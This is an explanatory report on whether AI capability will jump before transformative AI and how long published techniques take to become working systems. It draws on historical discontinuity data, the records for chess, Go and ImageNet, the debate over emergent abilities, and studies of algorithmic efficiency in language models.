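# Will a jump in capability come before transformative AI, and how long from a published technique to a working system?

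## What is being asked, and in what terms?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do the work people do by thinking, such as reading, planning, designing and proving theorems. Most of the progress since about 2020 has come from large language models, and researchers disagree about how far these models can go. Some expect them to change the world gradually, as companies build larger ones and train them better. Others think they lack the human ability to form new concepts from a little experience and keep them, and expect capability to jump once somebody finds a method that provides this ability.

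The first question is how likely a jump in capability is before transformative AI. The second is how long it would take anyone to build a working system if the missing method were published tomorrow.

### Language models, weights, compute and paradigms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and after each batch of predictions a procedure adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. The weights store what the model learns in training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), then trained it further to be more factual and to behave as OpenAI wanted. Training a model to predict text needs no human labels. Labelling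 data by hand is slow and had kept earlier training sets small, as MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) explains.

A model can work with anything its user shows it during a session, but its weights ordinarily don't change, so researchers treat lasting learning after release (continual learning) as a separate ability.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The largest models of 2022 took around 10^24 FLOP, or a trillion trillion operations, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson. Compute matters to forecasters because it helps them predict some results. For example, OpenAI predicted parts of GPT-4's performance from models that had used no more than a thousandth of its compute.

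That kind of prediction works inside a paradigm, a family of methods that share a basic way of learning. LLMs belong to one paradigm, and programs that learn the board game Go purely by playing against themselves belong to another. Nobody can predict a new paradigm's performance from the curve of an old one. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects AI to rise suddenly, worries that someone might develop a paradigm that works much better than present neural networks, which would make every forecast based on compute irrelevant.

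### How much change counts as transformative

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed version, under which any one of these would be enough:

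- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives a transition of that size.
- AI systems that could do, at roughly the cost of hiring people, the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016, or more than half of all wages.
- A technology that itself consists largely of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

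This report uses "transformative AI" in Karnofsky's sense, which sets a higher bar than it may seem to. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Luke Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than anything the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars produced. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* notes that some people set a lower bar, using the phrase for change on the scale of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity.

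Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are defined by what a system can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. AGI usually means a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence means one that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be less restrictive than either. A system that sped up a few important sciences and was poor at everything else could qualify. So AI with a serious gap in how it learns could still transform the world before anyone closes that gap.

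### Measuring a jump

People call all sorts of advances jumps. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, uses a definition that gives the word a size. In AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a discontinuity is an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would have led one to expect. Its size is the number of years that the same improvement would have taken at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the calculation, which for a trend in a straight line comes to

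$$\text{size of jump} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{last value}}{\text{previous gain per year}} - \text{years since the last value}$$

Suppose the best score on a measure has been rising by 2 points a year and stands at 100. The next year, the best system scores 132. The gain is 32 points, or 16 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the year that passed leaves a jump of about 15 years.

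The formula subtracts the elapsed time, so it gives zero if a field stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once, which only returns the field to its trend.

The size of the jump also depends on the trend fitted to the earlier points. If the measure had been growing by 10% a year instead of 2 points a year, the rise from 100 to 132 would equal about three years of progress, and the jump would be about two years. AI Impacts chooses the trend by judgment. It assumes a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly follow another shape, and it leans towards the exponential when in doubt. It calls a jump of ten to a hundred years moderate and one of a hundred years or more large, and it reserves the word "robust" for a clear break from a well-established trend. The 15-year jump above is moderate, and whether it is also robust depends on how steady the earlier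 growth of 2 points a year was.

AI Impacts sets aside jumps that come from the first unit of a new product, which takes the number of such products from zero to one and so counts, by the formula, as infinitely many years of progress. This matters for the argument about a missing ability, because the first machine to learn in some new way would trivially be a jump in the number of machines that learn that way. The claim is interesting only if capability jumps on a measure that was already moving, such as the range of tasks AI can do or the money it earns.

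### Fast progress, smooth progress and the choice of measure

A jump is a break from trend, and a trend can be very steep. If a measure has doubled every six months for years and continues to, it quadruples every year without a jump. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous because points a millimetre apart are close in height, but so steep that nobody would want to ski down it. Davidson expects AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, without any single leap. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), also separates speed, which is how quickly capability rises, from continuity, which it treats as a measure of surprise.

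"Takeoff" is the usual word for the period in which AI goes from having modest effects to far exceeding human ability. Writers describe a takeoff as slow or fast, but the labels mislead because even a "slow" takeoff can involve very fast economic growth. AI Impacts reports that the researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever sustained.

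Whether there was a jump also depends on what one measures. For example, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) estimates that nuclear weapons brought roughly 7,000 years of progress, at previous rates, in energy released per unit of weight, but finds no clear gain in explosive power per dollar.

AI progress can be measured in at least three ways, by test scores, economic value and what the public sees, and these measures can diverge. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how the economic measure can mislead. If AI accounts for 1% of an economy and doubles every year while everything else stands still, the whole economy grows by 1% in the first year, which nobody would notice, and by 24% in the sixth. The national accounts would show little growth at first and then a lot, even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout.

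Public attention is even more erratic. OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and many specialists took notice. ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and signed up a million people in five days, although the programmer Simon Willison (2025) cites OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman's recollection that nobody there had found it really useful. Most users thought AI had suddenly leapt forward, while people at OpenAI saw ChatGPT as one more product built on familiar methods. *Scale, schlep, and systems* credits the progress of those years to larger models and a lot of tedious work to make them usable, and adds that the speed of that progress surprised most experts too.

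### A jump to advanced AI and an explosion after it

Many arguments about sudden change in AI conflate two events, which Ben Garfinkel (2020) separated in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*. In "sudden emergence", AI systems stay mostly inconsequential for years before an abrupt jump to an extremely capable one. In "explosive aftermath", AI improves extremely rapidly to superintelligence once the first highly capable system exists. Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* describes the first as a discontinuity *to* AGI and the second as a discontinuity *from* it, and notes that people who say "hard takeoff" often don't make clear which they mean.

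Garfinkel described sudden emergence more vividly in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). In the "brain in a box" scenario, a phrase he borrowed from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the world has only narrow AI systems, which do specific things and have little effect. Then, over perhaps a month or even a day, one system appears that is about as able as a person at most kinds of thinking. He contrasted this with a smooth expansion, in which AI takes on more tasks every year and individual systems gradually become more general. On that path, the first machine that can do everything a person can do is not a major event, because it already beats people at most things and arrives in a world full of other very capable machines.

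A jump in capability and an explosion in AI progress could each happen without the other. Davidson forecasts an explosion without a jump. In his forecast, AI improves quickly but continuously until it reaches human level, then passes well beyond it in about a year because AI is by then doing most of the research on AI. AI Impacts adds that such an explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would come only a little faster than the last, though it might look like one to people living through it.

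The claim that AI needs a new way of learning implies that capability will emerge suddenly. If this is true, we should watch for a learning method, and people usually work on a method for some time before it succeeds.

### From a published idea to a working system

That history includes several dates, and writers who say "how long it took" often measure between different ones. An invented example shows how the dates differ.

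| Date | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Anyone can read how the technique works | January 2030 |
| First working demonstration | Somebody has it running, perhaps on a toy problem | January 2031 |
| Best available method | It beats every rival on a task people care about | January 2033 |
| Full-scale use | A developer builds it into its largest system | January 2034 |
| Equalled by others | A second group has a system just as good | October 2034 |

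The implementation lag is the time from a technique's publication to the first system that makes it work at a useful level. Here the lag is three years, assuming that a method becomes useful when it beats its rivals, not when it first works in a toy demonstration. Measuring to the demonstration would give one year, and measuring to full-scale use would give four. There is no fixed rule for what counts as useful, so a lag means little unless the reader knows which event marks its end.

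The replication lag is the time between one group building a working system and another group building one that equals it. In the example it is nine months, counted from the first full-scale system. It can be short even when the implementation lag was long, because the second group knows that the system can be built and may know a good deal about how.

Not every technique passes through these dates in order. A company can get a method working in private and publish it later, or never. Outsiders then learn of the idea and the result together, so they can't use the years of work between the two to prepare.

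The likelihood of a jump and the length of the lag are considered together because both affect how much warning people would get. Garfinkel's case for preferring gradual progress rests largely on the risk of being caught off guard. People can extrapolate the speed of computers and don't expect it to rise 10,000-fold overnight, whereas a brain-in-a-box breakthrough might come tomorrow, like the proof of a theorem. Gradual change also gives institutions time to form, and faults in AI systems show up in minor versions before disastrous ones. A jump would leave people without a trend to extrapolate, but a published technique could still give them warning. If a new learning method sits in the open literature for five years while its demonstrations improve, even a jump worth decades of progress comes with five years' notice, provided that somebody can pick out the right paper from the many that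 lead nowhere. So where developers publish, a jump gives little warning only if the implementation lag is also short. The replication lag then determines how long the makers of the first working system would have it to themselves.

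## How often have technologies jumped ahead of their trend?

Modest evidence from AI itself is enough to justify expecting a jump in AI if technologies jump often, but much stronger evidence is needed if they hardly ever do. From 2015 to 2020, AI Impacts investigated how common such jumps are.

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty on its website, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. For each suggestion it took up, it looked for a measure with usable historical data, such as the pounds of cotton one worker could clean in a day. It left around fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished. The rest yielded 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology.

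The researchers then applied the formula from the previous section to each new record. One jump did not change the rate they expected afterwards, but two fast records in a row did.

The researchers found 88 jumps worth ten years or more, which came from 63 events. Of these jumps, 39 were large (worth a century or more), but most of the large ones occurred in records too sparse or noisy for the researchers to call them robust. Ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. Eighteen of the 38 trends had no jump of even ten years.

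### The ten large jumps

| Year | Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | about 8,500 |
| 1858 | SS Great Eastern, a steamship | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
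| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | about 130 |
| 1945 | First nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
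| 1987 | YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

Several of these jumps owed little to new knowledge. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, could find no better reason for it than that the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea. It apparently never filled its holds, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years. The Paris Gun could shell Paris from 75 miles away, but it had a small payload and poor accuracy because it was meant to frighten people. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anybody wanted one.

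The 1858 telegraph cable shows how the calculation works. Until then, every message between Europe and North America went by ship. The record average speed for a crossing had risen from 10.98 knots in 1841 to 14.15 knots in 1856, a gain of 3.17 knots in 15 years. The cable took more than 16 hours to carry a 98-word message from the Queen, but it could carry 140 characters at the equivalent of about 455 knots. Dividing the gain by the old rate, and subtracting the two years that had passed since the last record, gives

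$$\frac{455 - 14.15}{3.17/15} - 2 \approx 2{,}084 \text{ years}$$

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the transatlantic telegraph cable 2,085 years ahead of the previous trend. The result depends heavily on the assumed trend. If the speed of ships was growing by a constant percentage, about 1.7% a year, the cable was only about 200 years ahead. The result also depends on the length of the message, which AI Impacts chose somewhat arbitrarily. Grace calculates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

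The 1919 flight is more useful for thinking about AI because it shows how steady progress can produce a jump. By 1909 the fastest liners averaged 26.06 knots, so ships had gained about 15 knots in 68 years, or 0.22 knots a year. John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a modified bomber at 106 knots. At the ships' rate of progress, gaining those 80 knots would have taken about 360 years from 1909, so the flight came about 350 years ahead of the trend.

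The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could already fly at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, as fast as the best liner of 1909. But no plane could set an Atlantic record until it could fly about 1,600 miles without landing, so sixteen years of improvements in speed showed up in the record all at once. Grace explains the missile jump the same way. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it first reaches about 7,000 knots. Anyone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted that jump. A new learning method might similarly improve for years on small problems without affecting the best AI systems until it could handle large ones.

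Superconductors come closest to the case of a missing method that someone suddenly finds. They carry electricity without resistance, but only when very cold. From 1911 to 1986 the record temperature rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year, and physicists understood the leading theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about that limit. This greatly surprised theorists but was only modestly ahead of the trend. It also gave about a year's warning of the large jump, which came when a related ceramic superconducted at over 90 kelvin.

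### A rate per trend and per year

Some events set records in more than one trend. For example, the Pyramid of Djoser counts three times, under three definitions of the tallest structure. The ten events therefore account for 14 large, robust jumps across 38 trends, or 0.37 per trend. Twelve of the trends (32%) had at least one such jump.

The yearly rate is harder to calculate, because some records go back thousands of years and others cover only a few. AI Impacts divided the number of jumps in each trend by that trend's length and averaged the results, which gave 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year.

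The period since 1800 provides a rough check. Removing the pyramid's three jumps leaves 11. If all 38 trends had covered two full centuries, the rate would be

$$\frac{11}{38 \times 200} \approx 0.0014 \text{ per trend per year}$$

Many of the trends cover much less time than that. If they averaged only one century, the rate would double to about 0.3% a year. So a typical trend in this collection had a 0.1% to 0.3% chance each year of jumping a century ahead.

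### A less selective survey

AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so its figures can't show how often an ordinary technology has one. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to fix this in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by starting from lists made for other purposes. Sempere took 50 technologies, including aviation, radar, condoms and roller coasters, from Wikipedia's pages on the history of technology and read enough about each to judge whether it had ever jumped. Sempere judged that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the technologies, or 24% of the sample, had jumps that Sempere called big, including printing, aluminium production, radar and the transistor.

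Sempere's rate is close to AI Impacts' 32%, although the two samples were put together very differently and the percentages count different things. Sempere judged whole technologies by impression, including those without good data, and "big" did not have to mean a century of progress. AI Impacts measured particular trends and discarded every jump that it couldn't clearly distinguish from noise, which lowered its rate, although its choice of sample raised it.

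An AI Impacts researcher who replied to the survey said the two estimates covered different parts of one process. Sempere had estimated how many technologies would become strong candidates for a jump, whereas AI Impacts' 32% was the share of strong candidates that passed every test. AI Impacts had already examined eight of Sempere's technologies, including seven that Sempere had listed as plausibly big jumps. It had found jumps in three, all large and robust. Multiplying Sempere's 24% by three-sevenths suggests that about 10% of technologies have a large, robust jump at some point. Sempere had reached 8% by assuming that a third of the 12 would survive closer study, but also argues that AI Impacts' test for robustness is too strict. For example, AI Impacts did not count the fall in book prices after the printing press because the earlier price data were so poor.

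To estimate the yearly rate, Sempere measured how long each technology had existed before its first big jump, counting from 1750 for the older ones and leaving out printing. The average was 88 years, which implies roughly a 1% chance per year for a technology that eventually jumps. Multiplying this by a 10% chance that a technology ever jumps gives 0.1% a year. This matches AI Impacts' rate, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems because Sempere took the one-third assumption from AI Impacts' results.

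### What surrounded the major advances

Averages like these reveal little about what a jump would look like to people living through it. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022), Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the AI Impacts investigation, describes patterns around important new capabilities such as flight, the laser and penicillin. Korzekwa presents the patterns as impressions and thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong.

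The clearest pattern is that first versions nearly always worked badly. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable failed within weeks. Alcock and Brown's first nonstop flight across the Atlantic ended in a crash landing in Ireland. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin produced too little to save the first patient.

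Korzekwa's explanation is that inventors reach a milestone soonest by giving up everything else. To build a bomber that can cross an ocean, for example, they sacrifice its ability to carry bombs. Theodore Maiman built the first laser using a simple design while his competitors worked on more practical ones. The atomic bomb is the main exception, because its makers needed a usable weapon at the first attempt and had very little material to experiment with.

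Improvement usually sped up after the first version of a new technology. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, but every six months for more than 15 years after the laser was invented in 1960. Across the whole collection, Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, we should expect fast progress to continue after a jump in AI. Computer hardware is a counterexample, since it has improved smoothly through several changes in technology.

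Famous advances also tended to follow less famous ones, which often shrank or eliminated the jump that Korzekwa had expected to find. Steamships had already cut the Atlantic crossing time by a factor of four during the century in which the telegraph and the aeroplane first crossed. Before penicillin, doctors had a syphilis drug so much better than its predecessors that people called it the "magic bullet". Wars and rising investment may help explain this pattern, because they drive many inventions at once. The pattern may also just reflect the general acceleration of technology between 1700 and 1950.

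Experts usually disagreed about what would work until somebody showed them. The engineers of the 1858 cable disputed how signals travel along very long wires, and this eventually led to the cable's failure. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work. Doubts and misunderstandings about penicillin delayed its development for about ten years. But these people mostly understood the outline of their problem and knew which questions were still open. So disagreement among AI researchers about whether a learning method will work is weak evidence that it won't.

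### How far the record can be trusted

AI Impacts acknowledges that it chose cases because they looked like jumps, and calls its rates a loose upper bound for similar technologies. It also followed some trends for only short periods, so it may have missed jumps, which would partly offset this bias. Grace says large jumps turned out to be more common than she had thought, partly because the researchers kept finding them where they weren't looking, though they were still not that common. Sempere's survey avoids most of the selection problem but depends on one person's judgment, and Sempere suspects that someone interested in jumps will see too many of them.

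The choice of measure is a more serious problem. In AI Impacts' collection, 16 trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting less robust jumps. The other 22 averaged 0.7. None of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had a large jump. Three trends tracked overall value, taking costs into account, and had no jumps at all. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, which is much closer to overall value than to a single feature, so the rate for all 38 trends is probably too high for it. But good data on value are scarce, and Grace warns that jumps in those trends would have been easier to miss.

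Some critics think measurement errs in the opposite direction, by making real upheavals look smooth. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that progress can look gradual in retrospect, once people know which measure to graph, even if it didn't look gradual at the time on the measures they cared about. A commenter on Sempere's survey similarly asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the perspective of the Aztecs. Sempere replied that the survey did not explain jumps away like this. It counted radar as a jump because progress was so rapid, even though radar went through several versions during the Second World War. I think the critics are right that people can be surprised even when the graph is smooth, but the question here is how likely a break from trend is.

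Heavily funded fields might also jump less often, because thousands of people trying to improve something should find most of the small steps, leaving fewer large ones to take at once. Some of the record supports this. Particle accelerators and telecommunications improved without a jump of even ten years, whereas hardly anybody was competing to build a ship like the Great Eastern. But the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile both came from enormous government programmes. Perhaps steady funding makes progress smoother and a sudden surge of money disrupts it. Grace lists the effect of effort as an open question. If steady funding does make progress smoother, a jump in AI is less likely, because AI has been heavily funded for years.

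A century of progress is also an extreme standard in a fast-moving field. If some measure of AI doubles every year, a hundred-year jump would multiply it by about 10^30. A ten-year jump would multiply it by about a thousand, which would already be momentous. The rate of robust jumps worth ten years or more is therefore more relevant to AI. AI Impacts found 20 of these, in 16 of its 38 trends. If we leave out the pyramid and repeat the calculation for the period since 1800, the rate is 17/(38 × 200), or 0.22% a year for each trend. It is about 0.45% if the trends covered only a century on average.

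### A starting probability

At those rates, a single broad measure of AI would have a 4 to 9% chance over the next twenty years of a robust jump equal to at least ten years of progress, and a 1 to 2% chance over the next five. These figures assume that the chance of a jump depends on how much time passes. It may depend more on how much research people do, in which case a few busy years of AI research could be as likely to produce a jump as several decades of shipbuilding.

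AI Impacts also measured jumps as a share of progress instead of over time. In an average trend, 14% of all progress came from large, robust jumps. If transformative AI corresponds to some level on a trend, then the chance that AI passes that level during a jump is about 14%, and probably lower given how AI Impacts chose its trends.

Before considering anything specific to AI, a reader could reasonably put the chance of a jump on the way to transformative AI at about 10%, though the evidence is loose enough that anything from 3% to 20% would be defensible. AI Impacts also considers the default chance quite low. Sempere put the chance of a large, robust jump in AI as high as 30%, based mostly on past forecasting experience, and expected that number to change substantially with more thought.

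## Has AI itself advanced in jumps?

AI's most famous breakthroughs were small jumps compared with the telegraph cable and the atomic bomb. The biggest single steps in chess, Go and image recognition were each worth roughly three to six years of earlier progress, less than the ten years AI Impacts requires for a moderate jump. The record for language models is more complicated, because one invention from 2017 may account for much of their seemingly steady improvement since.

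### Chess, Go and image recognition

Chess has the cleanest data. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against each other on standard hardware and gives each one an Elo rating, a score that rises when a player beats strong opponents. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, tracks the best program's rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. It reports very regular progress, with one notable step in 2008 equal to four years of progress at the usual rate. An earlier AI Impacts estimate put the step in 2007 and its size at a bit over five years of progress.

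Part of that step came from a change in the test's hardware. The association moved some programs to a much faster computer just as a new version of Rybka took the lead, and the average program on the list gained 120 points. But two other rating lists, which kept their old hardware, also rose sharply at about that time, so the software had suddenly improved too. Deep Blue's victory over the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the most famous event in computer chess, came during a period of steady progress on this list, although Deep Blue was a special-purpose machine that the association didn't test.

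The size of a jump in image recognition can depend heavily on the scale used to measure it. In the annual ImageNet contest, programs labelled photographs, and the winner's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet cut it to 16.4%. At the previous rate of 2.4 percentage points a year, that 9.4-point fall would have taken 3.9 years. It took one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. But errors get harder to remove as they become rarer, so AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also gives the jump on two other scales, as six years using the reciprocal of the error rate and four using its logarithm.

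None of these figures is very reliable, because only two earlier contests define the trend. Few people expected AlexNet's result, though its type of network dated back to at least 1998. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of the ImageNet photo collection, recalled in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* that people at the time "did not believe in data". AlexNet was still far from human performance. The better of two people who tried the task got 5.1% wrong, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*.

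People who expect a jump in AI most often cite Go. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. The strength of earlier programs is hard to chart because they played few rated games against people and ran on very different machines. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors hardly helped between about 2000 and 2006, because the programs couldn't make good use of them. A new search method in 2006 made that possible, and in late 2014 programmers began adding neural networks, which worked very well.

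The day before the match against Lee, Brundage (2016) judged in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, had expected such a victory to take another decade. But Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved one form of poker, had said in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. The best forecast came from Hiroshi Yamashita, who extrapolated the progress of Go programs in 2011 and predicted superhuman play in four years, one year off. Progress then slowed for a while, so the same extrapolation in early 2015 would probably have given a later date.

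Brundage attributes much of the step to resources. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two on its rival program. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program. With a single graphics processor, it would have rated only slightly above the best existing programs. Adding hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. Brundage suggests that if DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later, the same algorithms might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one leap.

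AlphaGo supports the idea that capability jumps more easily in fields with little funding. LLM research is well funded, but work on a learning method that nobody has yet tried on a large scale would have little funding.

Yudkowsky argues instead, in a passage quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, that AlphaGo contained very little new technology and yet broke the trend in Go ability. I think he is right, and that finding precursors for nearly every component is therefore poor evidence against a jump. But outsiders saw only the versions that DeepMind chose to reveal, and ability may have risen more gradually inside the company. Progress also stayed fast afterwards. By October 2017 DeepMind had a version that learned purely by playing itself. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* records that it won 89 of 100 games against the version that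 had beaten the world's top-ranked player in May.

AlphaGo looks less typical when compared with a broader sample. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found mostly incremental gains across six areas of computing, including chess and Go, with fairly smooth curves over periods of years.

### Skills that seemed to appear suddenly

The question came up again with language models because some of their skills seemed to appear without warning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks that small models almost always failed and larger ones could do. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores rose sharply. Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller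 models.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring created most of the effect. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. If a task needs ten correct steps and the errors are independent, a model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes the task with probability *p*^10.

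| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a task is scored as correct only when every step is right, a model whose accuracy on each step rises by a steady ten percentage points a year would seem to make little progress for the first two years and then improve suddenly. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the abrupt rise became gradual. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough score. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual improvement.

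The abrupt rise can still matter in practice, because a sum with most of its digits right is no use to someone who needs the correct answer. Usefulness may therefore jump even when the underlying skill improves smoothly, but anyone who tracks a smooth measure of that skill will have warning.

Later work supported part of the original claim. Some skills do have real thresholds, though researchers can predict at least some of them a short way ahead. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) found that on some tests models do no better than chance until their error at predicting text falls below a threshold, even when the scoring gives partial credit. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Charlie Snell and colleagues, 2024) showed that extra training on a task brings out the ability in smaller models. By extrapolating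 from this, the researchers could sometimes forecast when the ability would appear in models with up to four times as much training compute.

### What made training more efficient

Larger training budgets explain much of the progress in language models. Researchers isolate the contribution of better methods by estimating how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that efficiency had improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, doubling every eight months, which could suggest a steady stream of discoveries.

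In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the discoveries behind algorithmic progress by running ablations, experiments that remove one improvement at a time and measure how much more compute the network then needs to do equally well. They tested changes to the network's internal functions, the way it keeps track of word order, and the procedure that adjusts its weights. Most of these changes saved less than half the compute. All the tested improvements together, including the switch to the network design that LLMs now use, reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9 in small networks. Multiplying the separate gains would give a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

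The total rose to about 76-fold after adding other researchers' generous estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each token. That left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

Most of the missing gain depended on scale. Until 2017 the leading language models were LSTMs, networks that process text one word at a time and carry forward a compressed memory of it. The Transformer, which Google researchers published that year, can process every word in a passage at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly low standard, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They estimated by extrapolation that the Transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels.

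The mathematics is simple. Suppose the part of a model's error that training can remove falls as $A\,C^{-a}$ for the old method and as $B\,C^{-b}$ for the new one, where $C$ is training compute and $b$ is larger than $a$. Setting the two errors equal shows that the new method's advantage grows as

$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1-a/b}$$

If $a/b$ were 0.75, for example, the advantage would grow tenfold whenever compute grew 10,000-fold. If $a$ and $b$ were equal, the advantage would be the same at every scale, as it was for nearly all the smaller improvements.

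The other change that depended on scale corrected how developers divided compute between larger networks and more training text. A widely used rule from 2020, named after the researcher Jared Kaplan, assigned too much compute to network size. This mistake wasted more compute as training runs grew, and DeepMind researchers corrected it in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla.

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results to estimate the total gain at 2023 compute levels. Because the gains multiply, the shares below are calculated from logarithms.

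| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the other improvements counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The first two changes account for 88% of the gain in this reconstruction, or about 72% of the original 22,000-fold estimate. The reconstruction leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which might come from better data, smaller inventions or errors in the extrapolation. Those errors could be large because the biggest networks in the experiments had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the largest models of 2023, and researchers have not spent years learning to scale up LSTMs as they have with Transformers. The two changes still accounted for most of the total when the researchers varied the estimated difference in scaling by 25% in either direction.

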